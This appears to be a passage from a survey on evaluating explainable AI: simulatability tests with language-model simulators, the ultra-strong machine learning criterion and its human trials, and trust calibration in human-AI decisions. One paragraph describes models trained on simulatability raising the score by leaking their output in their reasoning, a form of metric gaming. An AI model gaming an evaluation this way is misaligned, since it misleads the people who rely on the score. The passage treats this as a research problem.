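In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) extended the student approach to translation. They present it as an automated alternative to human evaluation, which is costly and hard to scale. Their explanations are maps of how much each source word contributed to each translated word. They fed these maps into the attention mechanism of an untrained student and used the quality of its translations as a proxy for how useful the maps were. Maps based on the teacher's attention were among the most helpful for all three language pairs.

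Unlike Pruthi and colleagues, they let the student use the maps at test, including maps computed from the correct translation. They describe this as an idealised setting and use the scores only to compare methods. Still, a map with an entry for every translated word could reveal something about the translation, such as its length or word order. They also trained a separate network to reproduce the maps, and the maps it reproduced best also helped students most. This suggests that the ranking may depend on the student being a neural network, since a map may suit that kind of network without being any easier for a person to use.

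### Language models as test subjects

A large language model needs no training to act as a simulator. It can take instructions, examples and explanations from a prompt, much as a human participant would read them. The main advantage is low cost. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 combinations of datasets, models, explanation methods and prompts with GPT-4o-mini for about seven dollars. Each combination had 20 test texts, which makes nearly half a million predictions, more than 200 times as many as Hase and Bansal collected from students. Language models also carry nothing over from one prompt to the next, so a researcher can give the same test with and without explanations without the first run affecting the second.

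ConSim evaluates concept-based explanations, which describe patterns of activity inside a text classifier by listing words that trigger them. For a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short biographies, one concept might be "dentistry, teeth, board-certified", with a note that it counts towards "dentist". In the test, the simulator first reads a description of the task, sometimes with the concepts that matter most for each class. It then sees example texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts behind each one. Finally, it predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts without any explanation.

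Poché and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with two Gemini models. All three simulators ranked the same method of extracting concepts first and the others in nearly the same order. The researchers also cite a 2024 study by De Bona and colleagues in which language models' results correlated strongly with people's, but they acknowledge having no proof that human simulators would produce the same ranking. Agreement among language models is weak evidence that they would, since the models may all be taking the same shortcut.

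When the prompt used the real class names, explanations made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. The researchers suggested that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself without using the concepts, so they ran a second version with uninformative class names, replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0", for example. In this version, explanations clearly improved its predictions.

### High scores with nothing to learn from

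Two of the ConSim researchers and seven others examined both versions in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026). They first rebuilt the original test with new classifiers and a new simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B, and broadly reproduced the earlier ranking. The better methods of extracting concepts again outperformed no explanation, and the two worst stayed near the bottom.

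They then extended the test to six datasets, two other types of explanation (highlighted words and written reasons) and three more simulators (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4). They used 50 random selections of 40 texts each. In every selection, the classifier had classified half of the texts correctly and half incorrectly, and 20 texts served as examples and 20 as test cases.

In the version with the least information, simulators saw only a description of the task and the real class names, with no explanations or examples of what the classifier does. They matched more than 70 per cent of its outputs on several datasets. By the arithmetic above, they must have matched at least 40 per cent of its errors without having learned anything about it. The texts that the classifier got wrong may also have confused the simulators, or some of the "true" answers in the datasets may have been wrong.

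Explanations added little for Qwen, Gemma and Phi, whose average scores were around 64 to 68 per cent with or without them. Concepts generally added one to three points. Highlighted words produced a significant gain only for Qwen, and written reasons produced no significant gain for any of the three. Llama's average scores fell with every type of explanation, and four of the five falls were significant. A researcher who had used only Llama would have concluded that explanations are harmful.

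Poché and colleagues propose that the simulators mostly rely on what they already know about the task. Several results fit this account:

- On film reviews from IMDB, simulators with only the task description gave the true answer more than 90 per cent of the time. They matched the classifier about half of the time, as anyone who ignored it would.
- Changing what the prompt contained usually left individual predictions the same. Any two versions of the prompt agreed on 77 to 90 per cent of cases.
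- One method described "dentist" with the concept "dentistry, teeth, board-certified". Another offered only "scholarship, professor, faculty" as a concept that counts against it. On the three occupations that included dentists, both methods had an average score of 71.2 per cent.
- Explanations helped most on a dataset where the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, and prior knowledge was less useful.

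Telling the simulators explicitly to reproduce another classifier's outputs, even when they disagreed with them, did not help. Scores generally fell.

The gains may also have been small because the explanations contained little useful information. The researchers accept that their results do not prove that the simulators ignored the explanations. They argue that a flaw in the test is more plausible than a separate failure of each type of explanation, because the pattern recurred across all three types and three of the four simulators. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models might use the explanations better.

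### When hidden class names reward leakage

Hiding the class names stops a simulator from simply classifying the text itself, because the labels no longer show which class is which. But once the simulator works out what "Class_0" stands for, it can classify texts itself again.

Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately empty explanation that gave the name of the class in place of a concept. When the real names were visible, the explanation was that the output "surgeon" was associated with "surgeon", and the simulator did no better than with no explanation. When the names were hidden, the explanation was that "Class_0" was associated with "surgeon", and the simulator scored 14 points more than with no explanation and 2 points more than with the best real method.

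The best real method therefore gained about 12 points over no explanation in the hidden version. Without the empty explanation as a comparison, that would look like a large success. Words such as "dentistry" and "teeth" also reveal which class is "dentist", so much of the gain may come from decoding the names, though the test cannot measure how much. Hiding the class names inside the explanations as well would not prevent this, because synonyms and related words would still identify the classes.

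Such loopholes matter more when developers train models on the score. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that recent work trains models to produce reasoning that makes their outputs easier to simulate. A model can raise that score by stating its output more plainly in its reasoning. In 2020, Hase and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewarding explanations that helped a simulator predict the output and penalising those that let it do so without the input. For one model, leakage on the commonsense questions fell from 86 to 75 per cent. But with the more stable of their two training methods, only one of four changes in LAS was significant.

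### What carries over to tests with people

Poché and colleagues recommend that researchers include many model errors among the test cases, as Hase and Bansal, and Pruthi and colleagues, had already done in studies with people. The overall score then no longer shows how well people would predict the model in everyday use, but researchers can calculate this if they report accuracy separately for the model's correct outputs and its errors. If officers match 90 per cent of the loan list's correct outputs and 50 per cent of its errors, and the list is correct for 85 per cent of applicants, their everyday accuracy is 0.85 × 90 + 0.15 × 50 = 84 per cent.

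They also recommend adding a baseline explanation that only leaks the output. In a human study, one group of officers could read "this applicant falls into the refusal category" while another reads the actual rule. If both groups do equally well, the test has not shown that officers learned anything from the rule. This baseline is less necessary when the test withholds explanations from the final cases, although if the class names are hidden, one explanation can still reveal what all the outputs mean.

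Another recommendation is to use new or difficult tasks that the simulator cannot solve from prior knowledge. Experimenters have long done this with people. Lage and colleagues used tasks about invented aliens, and Slack and colleagues used unnamed numbers. Such tasks isolate what participants learn from the model, but they remove the knowledge that a real loan officer would use at work, so the results may not apply at a bank.

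With human participants, the advice to repeat the test with many random selections, and to report effect sizes as well as significance, means recruiting enough people and varying the cases they see. Poché and colleagues' final recommendation, to use several simulators and favour the more capable ones, applies only partly. Results can differ between experts and novices, as they did between Llama and Qwen, so it makes sense to report the two groups separately. But a bank that wants to know whether its officers can use the loan list has to test those officers, even if other people would score higher.

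## Whether studying a model improves a person's own performance

A loan officer may be able to predict every output of the loan list and still be no better than before at telling who will repay. Donald Michie's 1988 ultra-strong criterion requires her to get better at judging applicants herself.

The criterion is the last of three that Michie proposed for learning systems, each of which adds to the one before. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, summarise them:

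- *Weak*: the system's predictions become more accurate with more data.
- *Strong*: the system also provides its hypotheses in symbolic form, for example as rules.
- *Ultra-strong*: the system also teaches its hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied the training data alone.

The algorithm that produced the loan list meets the weak criterion if more records make it more accurate, and the strong criterion because its output is a set of rules. Whether it meets the ultra-strong criterion depends on whether studying those rules improves the loan officers' own performance.

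*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games, puts most modern machine learning at the weak level, including AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It describes the strong criterion more loosely, as requiring hypotheses and explanations. By that description, a language model that writes a fluent paragraph about its answer might qualify even if the paragraph has little to do with how the model reached the answer. The ultra-strong criterion requires more than fluent writing, because the people who read the explanation must then take a test.

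### From a criterion to a score

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues defined the quantities needed to test whether studying a model improves a person's performance in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). According to Kovalerchuk and colleagues, the paper defines a program's comprehensibility as the mean accuracy with which people can use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly, once they can no longer see it. The new cases are a random sample from the program's domain. Comprehensibility is defined for a particular population, so the same program can be comprehensible to statisticians but not to loan officers.

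Inspection time is the mean time people spend studying the program before they apply it. It should be considered together with the comprehensibility score. If officers get 80 per cent right after one minute with one list and after 20 minutes with another, both lists have the same comprehensibility score, but the first is easier to learn.

A high score doesn't show that the program taught people anything, since they might have done just as well without it. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, therefore define the explanatory effect as a difference:

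explanatory effect = mean score after studying the machine's output − mean score after studying the examples alone.

Suppose a bank divides 80 trainee officers at random into two groups. One group studies the records of 50 past applicants, including whether each repaid. The other group studies the same records along with the loan list. Both groups then put everything away and judge new applicants. If the records-only group gets 70 per cent right and the group that also saw the list gets 78 per cent right, the explanatory effect is 8 points and the list is beneficial. If the group that saw the list gets only 64 per cent right, the effect is −6 points and the list is harmful. A difference small enough to be due to chance counts as no observable effect.

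The subtraction resembles the explanation gain in forward simulation, but an officer now scores a point for being right about the applicant rather than for matching the list.

### Learning a relational concept

Muggleton and colleagues worked with inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that produces rules about how things are related. These rules can connect several people, unlike those in the loan list, which each describe a single applicant. For example, X is a great-grandparent of Y if X is a parent of someone who is a parent of someone who is a parent of Y.

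The participants could not reliably infer a relational concept from training examples alone, but they could apply the definition the system had learned to new cases. King (2026) calls this the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. The choice of concept probably helped, because even a perfect definition makes little difference to people's scores when they can easily learn the concept from examples.

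Intermediate concepts can make a definition much shorter. A system given only "mother" and "father" needs eight rules to define "great-grandparent", one for each sequence such as mother, father, mother. If it first defines "parent", it needs two rules for that and one more for "great-grandparent". Researchers call this step predicate invention. In a 2017 study, Schmid and colleagues examined how it affects human comprehension.

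The shorter definition helps only if people can understand the new concept. King notes that systems have often invented concepts with no clear meaning. A program might call its new concept "p1", and the reader has to work out that it means "parent". Newly defined concepts also slowed readers in experiments by Lage and colleagues, but those readers had the definitions in front of them. Someone who has to remember the whole program may benefit more from fewer rules.

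### A game with helpful and harmful rules

Ai and colleagues tested whether explanations could harm people's performance as well as improve it. They first taught people strategies for noughts and crosses, in three trials with undergraduates, German middle-school students and online workers. None of the trials showed a consistent effect. The researchers suggest that the adults already played too well to improve much, and that the explanations overwhelmed the younger students.

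They then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, which has three islands with three territories each. Every territory has one or more resources, and a player wins by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The possible moves and winning combinations are the same in both games, but the layout hides this.

The learning system MIPlain produced rules for positions that the first player can win in one, two or three moves. The rules refer to pairs. A player has a pair when they hold two parts of a winning combination and the third is still free. The researchers explained pairs to all participants, so any advantage from the explanations had to come from something else in them.

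Participants answered 15 questions about the best move, trained on nine positions, and then answered rotated or mirrored versions of the same 15 questions. During training, everyone saw which of two moves was right, and half also saw an explanation in text and pictures based on the learned rules. The main analysis covered 58 of the 90 online workers, 29 in each group, whose first scores were close to average.

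| Position | Learned rule in plain words | Result for people who saw explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Winnable in one move | Make the move that wins | No benefit |
| Winnable in two moves | Make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none | Better than self-taught players (p = 0.028) |
| Winnable in three moves | Make a move that gives you one pair and, after your opponent blocks it, leaves you able to win in two | Performance fell (p = 0.005) |

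The rule for two moves is useful because an opponent can block only one pair at a time. The rule for three moves includes that rule and adds conditions. Someone who remembers only "make one pair" may pick a move that her opponent can block without giving her an advantage. Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to this kind of partial learning.

The evidence for harm is less direct than the definition requires. The p-value of 0.005 is for the drop in the explained group's performance after training, whereas the explanatory effect compares that group with the self-taught one. The paper does conclude that people did significantly worse than with unaided learning. A parallel trial with university students found no reliable effect, but its main analysis included only nine students, just two of whom were self-taught.

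### The cognitive window

Michie argued that programs suit human understanding only if they balance storage and computation. A table of the best move in every noughts and crosses position would be quick to use but very hard to memorise, whereas the instruction "consider every possible continuation" is easy to memorise but slow to carry out. Ai and colleagues developed this idea into a cognitive window, with one constraint on learning a set of rules and another on using it.

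The learning constraint treats a person as someone who searches through possible sets of rules for one that fits. The number of possible sets is

(m × p^(j + 1))^n,

where n is the number of rules, m is the number of templates that a rule can follow, p is the number of basic concepts and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. The game has four templates, two basic concepts (making a move and counting pairs) and at most two conditions per rule. Each extra rule therefore multiplies the number of possibilities by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two rules give 1,024 possibilities, four give about a million, and seven give about 34 billion. According to the conjecture, explanations become harmful when this number exceeds what the people in question can search.

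The other constraint concerns the effort of applying the rules. Ai and colleagues estimate it by adding up the symbols a person has to keep in mind at each step. A board of nine cells counts as 10 symbols, one for the board and one for each cell. The question "what move can I make from this board?" counts as 12, because it contains the board, the idea of a move and an unknown. The answer contains two boards and counts as 21, and one more symbol marks success, so the total for finding a single legal move is 34. They compare the total for the learned rules with the total for a basic solution, which uses as few background concepts as possible. If the total for the learned rules is the same or higher, there should be no benefit under the conjecture.

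This fits the results for the game. The rule for winning in one move saves no effort, because a player has to look for a winning move anyway. The rule for two moves replaces a search through the opponent's replies with counting pairs, and it is short enough to learn. The rule for three moves also saves effort, but it consists of seven smaller rules once everything it refers to is written out.

However, the researchers estimated the learning limit after the trial, from how many parts of the three-move rule participants could describe. This was about two for the online workers and four for the students. The researchers then noted that seven parts exceeded both limits and that performance had fallen, so the same trial supplied both the limit and the evidence for it. A stronger test would measure the limit with one set of rules and use it to predict which other rules will help or harm people's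 performance.

The effort constraint has a different weakness. It predicts that some explanations will bring no benefit, so an experiment too small to detect a benefit will seem to confirm the prediction.

### Teaching an easier concept first

If people can take in only a few rules at a time, a teacher can present a complicated procedure in parts. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tried this with merge sort, a method for putting things in order. One part of the method is merging, which combines two ordered rows by repeatedly taking the smaller of their front items. Merge sort starts with single items and keeps merging until one ordered row remains.

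A learning system produced rules for merging and sorting. It needed five rules and six concepts to define sorting without the merging rules, but only three rules and eight concepts once it had them. The researchers compare the natural logarithms of 6⁵ = 7,776 and 8³ = 512, which are about 9.0 and 6.2. The space to search is much smaller after learning to merge, so they predicted that learning to merge first would help people too.

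Participants put pictures of fruit in order of their hidden weights by comparing two at a time on a balance. Half learned to merge before learning to sort, and the other half learned in the opposite order. Within each half, some saw explanations of merging based on the learned rules. Nobody saw an explanation of sorting. The study recruited 124 online workers and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were close to average, in groups of 19 or 20.

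People who learned to merge first did significantly better on the sorting test than people who learned to sort first (p = .001). Everyone took this test last, so the merge-first group took it straight after practising sorting, while the other group had lessons on merging in between. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the position of a lesson can affect memory, so more recent practice could explain some of the advantage.

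The explanations had no significant effect on scores for either skill. The researchers had predicted this for merging, because the learned rules were no easier to apply than a basic solution, but they had expected a benefit for sorting.

The researchers also compared the pairs of fruits each person weighed with the pairs that 24 versions of standard sorting algorithms would compare. Among people who learned to merge first and saw explanations, the number who used something like quick sort rose from 7 of 20 in training to 13 in the test. Quick sort divides items into those lighter and those heavier than a chosen item, then repeats this within each group. Answers that followed this pattern scored higher than the group's other answers (0.83 compared with 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1). Among people who learned to merge first without explanations, the number who used something like merge sort rose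 from 2 to 9, but this did not improve their scores.

The findings on changes in strategy are tentative because the researchers also analysed other strategies and reported the most distinctive results. In the group that learned to sort first and saw no explanations, the number using insertion sort, a simpler method, rose from 7 to 18 of the 19 people, and answers using it scored much higher than the group's other answers. People could evidently find a successful strategy without the system's explanations.

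### A trial with generated explanations

In the game and sorting studies, researchers turned the learned rules into readable explanations by hand. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had language models do most of this work. A system first learned logic programs for finding faults in electrical circuits. Two language models that specialise in code described what the programs did, and another model combined the descriptions into an explanation for people without technical training.

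The programs contained a strategy for choosing a test. If one of eight gates in a circuit is faulty, the best first test leaves four suspects whatever the result. A test that separates one gate from the other seven will usually rule out only one. The researchers scored each choice by its expected information,

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of suspects in the smaller group. A split of four and four gives 1, two and six gives 0.81, and one and seven gives 0.54. Some circuits had no even split, so the researchers rescaled the scores to give the best available test a score of 1 and a useless test a score of 0.

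The study recruited 150 people through Prolific and excluded six who took more than two minutes per question on average. Of the 144 who remained, 40 taught themselves, 62 read the generated explanations and 42 read concise explanations written by experts. All groups received visual feedback on their answers during training, and the two groups with explanations also saw the relevant parts of the circuit highlighted.

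Participants then chose the first test in 15 new problems, five each on circuits, water systems and ordered lists. Training had used only circuits. The other two domains had the same underlying structure, so they measured whether people could transfer the strategy. The table gives the p-values from the preregistered comparison of the three groups.

| Domain | Goal | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical circuits | Find the faulty gate | .32 |
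| Water systems | Find the clog | .85 |
| Ordered lists | Find a number | .41 |

None of the differences was significant, so the system did not meet the ultra-strong criterion. With about 40 to 60 people per group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit but would probably have detected a large one.

The experts' explanations looked more helpful in an exploratory analysis, in which Ai and colleagues separated participants by their score on the first test question. Among the 56 who scored well on it, those who had read the experts' explanations did better on circuits than those who had taught themselves (p = .046) and those who had read the generated explanations (p = .038). Both differences were large, at about one standard deviation. The generated explanations again showed no advantage over self-teaching.

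The analysis relies on a single question to identify good starters, and its 56 people were split into three groups that averaged fewer than 20 each. The advantage appeared in the other two domains only when the data were divided further. For lists, it appeared among good starters who spent longer reading. For water systems, it appeared among good starters who read quickly, but only on the harder questions, and the comparison with self-teaching narrowly missed significance (p = .052). If concise explanations help people who start well, it is odd that slower readers benefited in one domain and quicker readers in another. A new trial would have to specify the subgroup in advance.

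### High ratings from language models

Before the trial, Ai and colleagues had three language models rate explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. Unlike the automated simulators in other studies, these models made no predictions. The generated explanations scored higher than the handwritten templates from the game and sorting studies, which the models described as having little context or depth.

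Ai and colleagues conclude that such ratings do not predict what people learn. Their generated explanations were longer and more structured, while the experts' explanations focused on the main decision rule. The rating criteria included no penalty for the extra material, although it may have taken more effort to absorb than the task justified.

However, the trial did not compare generated explanations with those templates. People in the third group read new explanations by experts, which had served as reference answers for the language models. A direct test would have people learn from the same explanations that the models rated. Still, the generated explanations earned high ratings but produced no detectable improvement, which shows that a high rating cannot replace a human test.

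Explanations with plain mistakes could also get high ratings. When the researchers checked the highest-scoring explanations for one training task, they found that some ignored the structure of the circuit, and they chose a different one for the trial.

### Good teaching or comprehension of the model

King includes a version of Michie's criterion in his standard for AI scientists, which are systems that form hypotheses and test them by experiment. His test is whether scientists who study a system's discovery can then make predictions, design experiments or solve problems that they could not before. He counts a controlled study of human performance as strong evidence of this. In 2026 the criterion is still a goal for new systems, and King's example of a system that met it comes from the experiments of Muggleton and colleagues.

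Better performance alone does not show that people understood the model. A loan officer who reads the list might remember only that missed payments are a bad sign. That could improve her judgement of applicants considerably, but she could not work out the list's output for Mr Hale. Ai and colleagues describe a positive explanatory effect as a necessary condition for ultra-strong machine learning, so there may be other conditions. Michie's wording also requires the system to teach its hypothesis, not just something useful.

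In the sorting study, the people who learned to merge first and saw explanations moved towards quick sort, although the system had learned merge sort. If this had raised their scores, a bank or school would have been pleased, but the improvement would have come from a method other than the model's.

In the Island Game, 30 of the online workers also described the strategy behind some of their moves. For positions winnable in two moves, where explanations had improved performance, people who had seen explanations gave 2 good descriptions out of 37, and self-taught players gave 1 out of 33. Ai and colleagues mostly asked about moves that people had got wrong or hesitated over, so these figures probably understate what people knew. Still, there is little evidence here that the online workers could state the rule they had studied.

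The way researchers present a model can also account for an improvement. In the game study, they adjusted the wording by hand, added pictures and contrasted good moves with bad ones. A skilled teacher might have achieved the same result with a strategy from a book. To find out how much the learned rules contributed, an experiment would need a third group, taught with equal care by someone who had never seen the model. It could also include questions on which the model's method and other good methods lead to different answers.

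### Understanding a model that is wrong

The studies of games, sorting and circuits all taught correct procedures, so a person who followed the procedure perfectly would also get the task right. Most learned models make mistakes, so a person who follows one perfectly will get some cases wrong. In the example below, the loan list is right about 85 of 100 new applicants. The table shows two invented scores for each of three officers, who first predict which applicants will repay and then predict the list's output.

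| Officer | Right about repayment | Right about the list's output |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised the list and follows it | 85 | 100 |
| Studied only past records and uses her own judgement for both questions | 88 | 83 |
| Knows the list and recognises 10 of its 15 mistakes | 95 | 100 |

The officer who memorised the list can predict all its outputs, and in that sense she understands it perfectly. But she is right about three fewer applicants than the colleague who studied only the records, so by Michie's comparison the list has lowered her performance. Trainees who would get 70 per cent right by themselves would gain 15 points from memorising the same list, and with them it would pass the test. Whether a model meets the ultra-strong criterion therefore depends on how much its readers already know, as well as on how clearly it conveys what it has learned.

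King adds the requirement that an explanation be faithful to the evidence and reasoning that produced the result. This would rule out a lesson that improves people's performance by correcting the model without telling them. Suppose a bank's trainer noticed that the job rule leaves out debt and taught officers to check debts as well. The officers might judge applicants better than before but be wrong about what the list does. If the bank looked only at their repayment scores, it would credit the list with an improvement that came from the trainer's correction. If it also asked officers to predict the list's outputs, it could detect the misunderstanding from their wrong answers about applicants with large debts.

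## Trust calibration: following a model when it is right and not when it is wrong

A bank that uses the loan list will probably leave the final decision to an officer, who can accept or reject the list's output. The list is correct for 85 of 100 applicants, so she should accept most of its outputs and reject a few. Trust calibration is how closely people's reliance on a model's predictions matches how often those predictions are right. Most experiments have found that showing people the reasons for a prediction improves calibration little or not at all, though designers often hope it will help.

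### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Stated trust is what people report about a model in a survey, such as a rating of 6 out of 7 for trustworthiness, while reliance is what they do with its predictions. An officer can rate the loan list highly and still override a third of its outputs. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) cites evidence that self-reported trust may be a poor guide to behaviour, and it measures only behaviour.

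Reliance is appropriate when the person follows right predictions and overrides wrong ones.

| | Person follows the model | Person overrides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Model is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate override |

*From Text to Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance as the share of the model's wrong predictions that a person follows, and under-reliance as the share of its right predictions that the person does not follow.

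Suppose two branches of the bank each use the loan list for 100 applicants, and each follows it 80 times.

| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the list when it is right | 68 of 85 | 78 of 85 |
| Follows the list when it is wrong | 12 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 8% |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 13% |
| Right final decisions | 71 | 91 |

Branch A follows the list equally often whether it is right or wrong, so its officers' 20 overrides are no better than overrides chosen at random. They make 14 more mistakes than the list would have made alone, while Branch B's officers make six fewer. Both branches follow the list 80 per cent of the time, so a manager who looked only at that rate could not tell them apart.

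An officer does better than the list only if she catches more of its errors than she adds by overriding right outputs. There are 15 errors to catch and 85 right outputs to spoil, so if she overrides a share c of the errors and a share u of the right outputs, she needs

15c > 85u.

If she catches half of the errors, she must override fewer than 9 per cent of the right outputs to do better than the model alone. That limit falls as the model gets more accurate.

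These rates treat agreement as reliance, but an officer who agrees with the list may have reached the same decision without it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance cannot be inferred in such cases, so it records the person's own decision first and looks only at cases where that decision differs from the model's. Suppose an officer is at first wrong about 20 applicants whom the list gets right, and changes her mind about 15 of them. Her relative reliance on the model is 15/20 = 0.75. If she is at first right about eight applicants whom the list gets wrong, and sticks to her decision for four, her relative self-reliance is 4/8 = 0.5. The drawback is that officers at a real bank may see the model's output before forming their own view.

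### Weight of advice

When a prediction is a number, people can follow it part of the way. The weight of advice measures how far:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Suppose a valuer estimates that a flat will sell for 800,000, then sees a model's prediction of 1,200,000 and changes her estimate to 1,000,000. She has moved 200,000 of the 400,000 between her first estimate and the prediction, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the model and 1 if she had adopted its prediction.

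A high weight of advice is not good in itself, because the formula does not include the true price. Hers is 0.5 whatever the flat sells for. If it sells for 1,150,000, raising her estimate from 800,000 to 1,000,000 has cut her error from 350,000 to 150,000. If it sells for 850,000, the same change has raised her error from 50,000 to 150,000.

The weight she ought to give depends on how accurate she and the model are. If their errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that minimises her average squared error is

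p² ÷ (p² + m²),

where p and m are the standard deviations of her errors and the model's. If hers is 200,000 and the model's is 100,000, the best weight is 0.8. For unusual flats on which the model's is 400,000, it falls to 0.2. A well-calibrated valuer would therefore move a long way towards the model on ordinary flats and only a little on unusual ones, and an average over all flats would conceal whether she did.

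The measure is also undefined when the first estimate equals the prediction, and it is erratic when the two are close. Because it uses absolute values, a valuer who moved away from the model's prediction, from 800,000 to 600,000, would also score 0.5. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used weight of advice in their apartment-price experiments to compare people who were shown more or less of the same model's workings.

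### Showing confidence and showing reasons

A model can help people calibrate their trust by reporting how likely each prediction is to be right. Zhang and colleagues compared this with showing reasons for the prediction. In their first experiment, 72 people on Mechanical Turk read eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census and predicted whether that person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. They then saw information from a model and chose between their own prediction and the model's. They earned five cents for a right final answer and lost two for a wrong one.

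Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. The researchers also varied whether people saw the model's prediction or had to decide without seeing it whether to hand the case over to the model. After 20 practice cases with feedback, everyone judged 40 more, drawn equally from five bands of the model's confidence between 50 and 100 per cent.

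People who saw the model's confidence chose its prediction more often when that confidence was above 80 per cent (p < .001). People who did not see it chose the model's prediction about equally often in every confidence band, so practice had evidently not taught them to recognise the cases on which the model was likely to fail.

Better calibration did not lead to better decisions. The model got 75 per cent of the test cases right and people got 65 per cent right unaided, but displaying the model's confidence did not significantly change final accuracy. Zhang and colleagues explain that the same cases were hard for the model and for people. Participants were less accurate than the model in every confidence band, so when they rightly distrusted an uncertain prediction, they had no better answer to replace it with. When the model's confidence was high, they mostly agreed with it already.

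The second experiment showed participants a bar chart instead of the model's confidence. The chart used the Shapley method to divide each prediction among the eight facts, and showed whether each fact pushed the prediction towards a high or a low income. Participants followed the model about equally often at all levels of its confidence, as people had with no extra information, and final accuracy did not improve.

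This is weak evidence against explanations, because only nine people saw them. The researchers compared these nine with two groups of nine from the first experiment, and a comparison that small can detect only a large effect. The chart did contain a clue to the model's confidence, since the orange and blue bars nearly cancel out when the model is unsure. Zhang and colleagues suspect the explanations failed because people without training in machine learning checked whether the longest bar made sense instead of using this clue. The longest bar was often marital status, which is a sensible predictor of income whether or not the prediction is right.

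Shapley charts are post-hoc explanations, so the finding may not transfer to a model that people can read in full. But a short scoring system also lists positive and negative points, and a reader who checks only whether the largest item is plausible would also miss a close result there.

### Whether explanations help people and models do better together

By 2020, several studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that the model alone did better than people assisted by it in every study they reviewed that allowed the comparison. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the model alone 87 per cent, and people with the model 75 per cent. Anything that made people follow the model more often would have raised their accuracy, even if it made them no better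 at recognising the model's errors.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and models were about equally accurate, to test whether explanations help people and models reach complementary performance, meaning that a person with a model is more accurate than either alone. The 1,626 participants, about 100 in each condition, judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 reasoning questions from a law school admission test. For the reviews, the models were right 84 per cent of the time and the largest bonuses started at 90 per cent accuracy, so copying the model would not earn them.

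One group worked alone, and another saw the model's prediction and confidence. The remaining groups also saw explanations. For reviews, these were words or phrases highlighted by either LIME or one of the researchers. For the law questions, they were short written arguments adapted from or modelled on a preparation book. Some groups saw explanations only for the model's answer, while others also saw explanations for its second choice.

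People working with the model did better than people alone or the model alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time unaided and 89 per cent with the model's prediction and confidence. Adding highlights for the predicted answer gave 88 per cent. None of the explanations significantly improved on showing just the prediction and confidence in any task.

On the beer reviews and law questions, showing people reasons for the model's answer made them more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the overall figures. On the book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the model was wrong. People found most of the model's errors there easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes made participants wary.

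They also tried showing the case for the second answer only when the model was unsure. As intended, people agreed with uncertain predictions less often, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. Like Zhang's participants, they needed to know the right answer as well as have a reason to doubt the model's.

The main study used large neural networks, with explanations from LIME or from people. A pilot study on the beer reviews makes it less likely that the explanations failed because they described the models inaccurately. It used a logistic regression and highlighted words according to the model's own weights. With 50 people per condition, explanations again produced no significant improvement in overall accuracy, and people still seemed to follow the model more even when it was wrong. Highlights that did not seem to fit the model's behaviour confused some participants.

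The pilot comes closer to testing a readable model, but participants saw only the influential words in one review at a time. The result may not hold for a four-line rule list that an officer can read in full before seeing any applicants.

Participants' accounts suggest that few used the explanations to check the model. In a sample of 409 written answers about how they had used the model, 17 people said they used the explanations to judge its reasoning, and 29 said they used them to skim the text faster.

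### When an explanation makes checking cheap

If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people have little reason to do it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that this accounts for some of the disappointing results. They see over-reliance as a choice that people make by weighing effort against reward. In a simplified version of their argument, a person checks a prediction when

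chance that it is wrong × value of correcting it > effort of checking.

If a model is wrong 20 per cent of the time, checking its answer is worth up to 10 cents of effort when a right answer is worth 50 cents, but only up to 0.2 cents when a right answer is worth one cent.

They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. With four exits, someone guessing at random would agree with a quarter of the model's errors, rather than the half expected with two possible answers. The "AI" was simulated to be right exactly 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent people managed in pilot studies. Explanations showed the route to the suggested exit, and when the suggestion was wrong, that route went through a wall.

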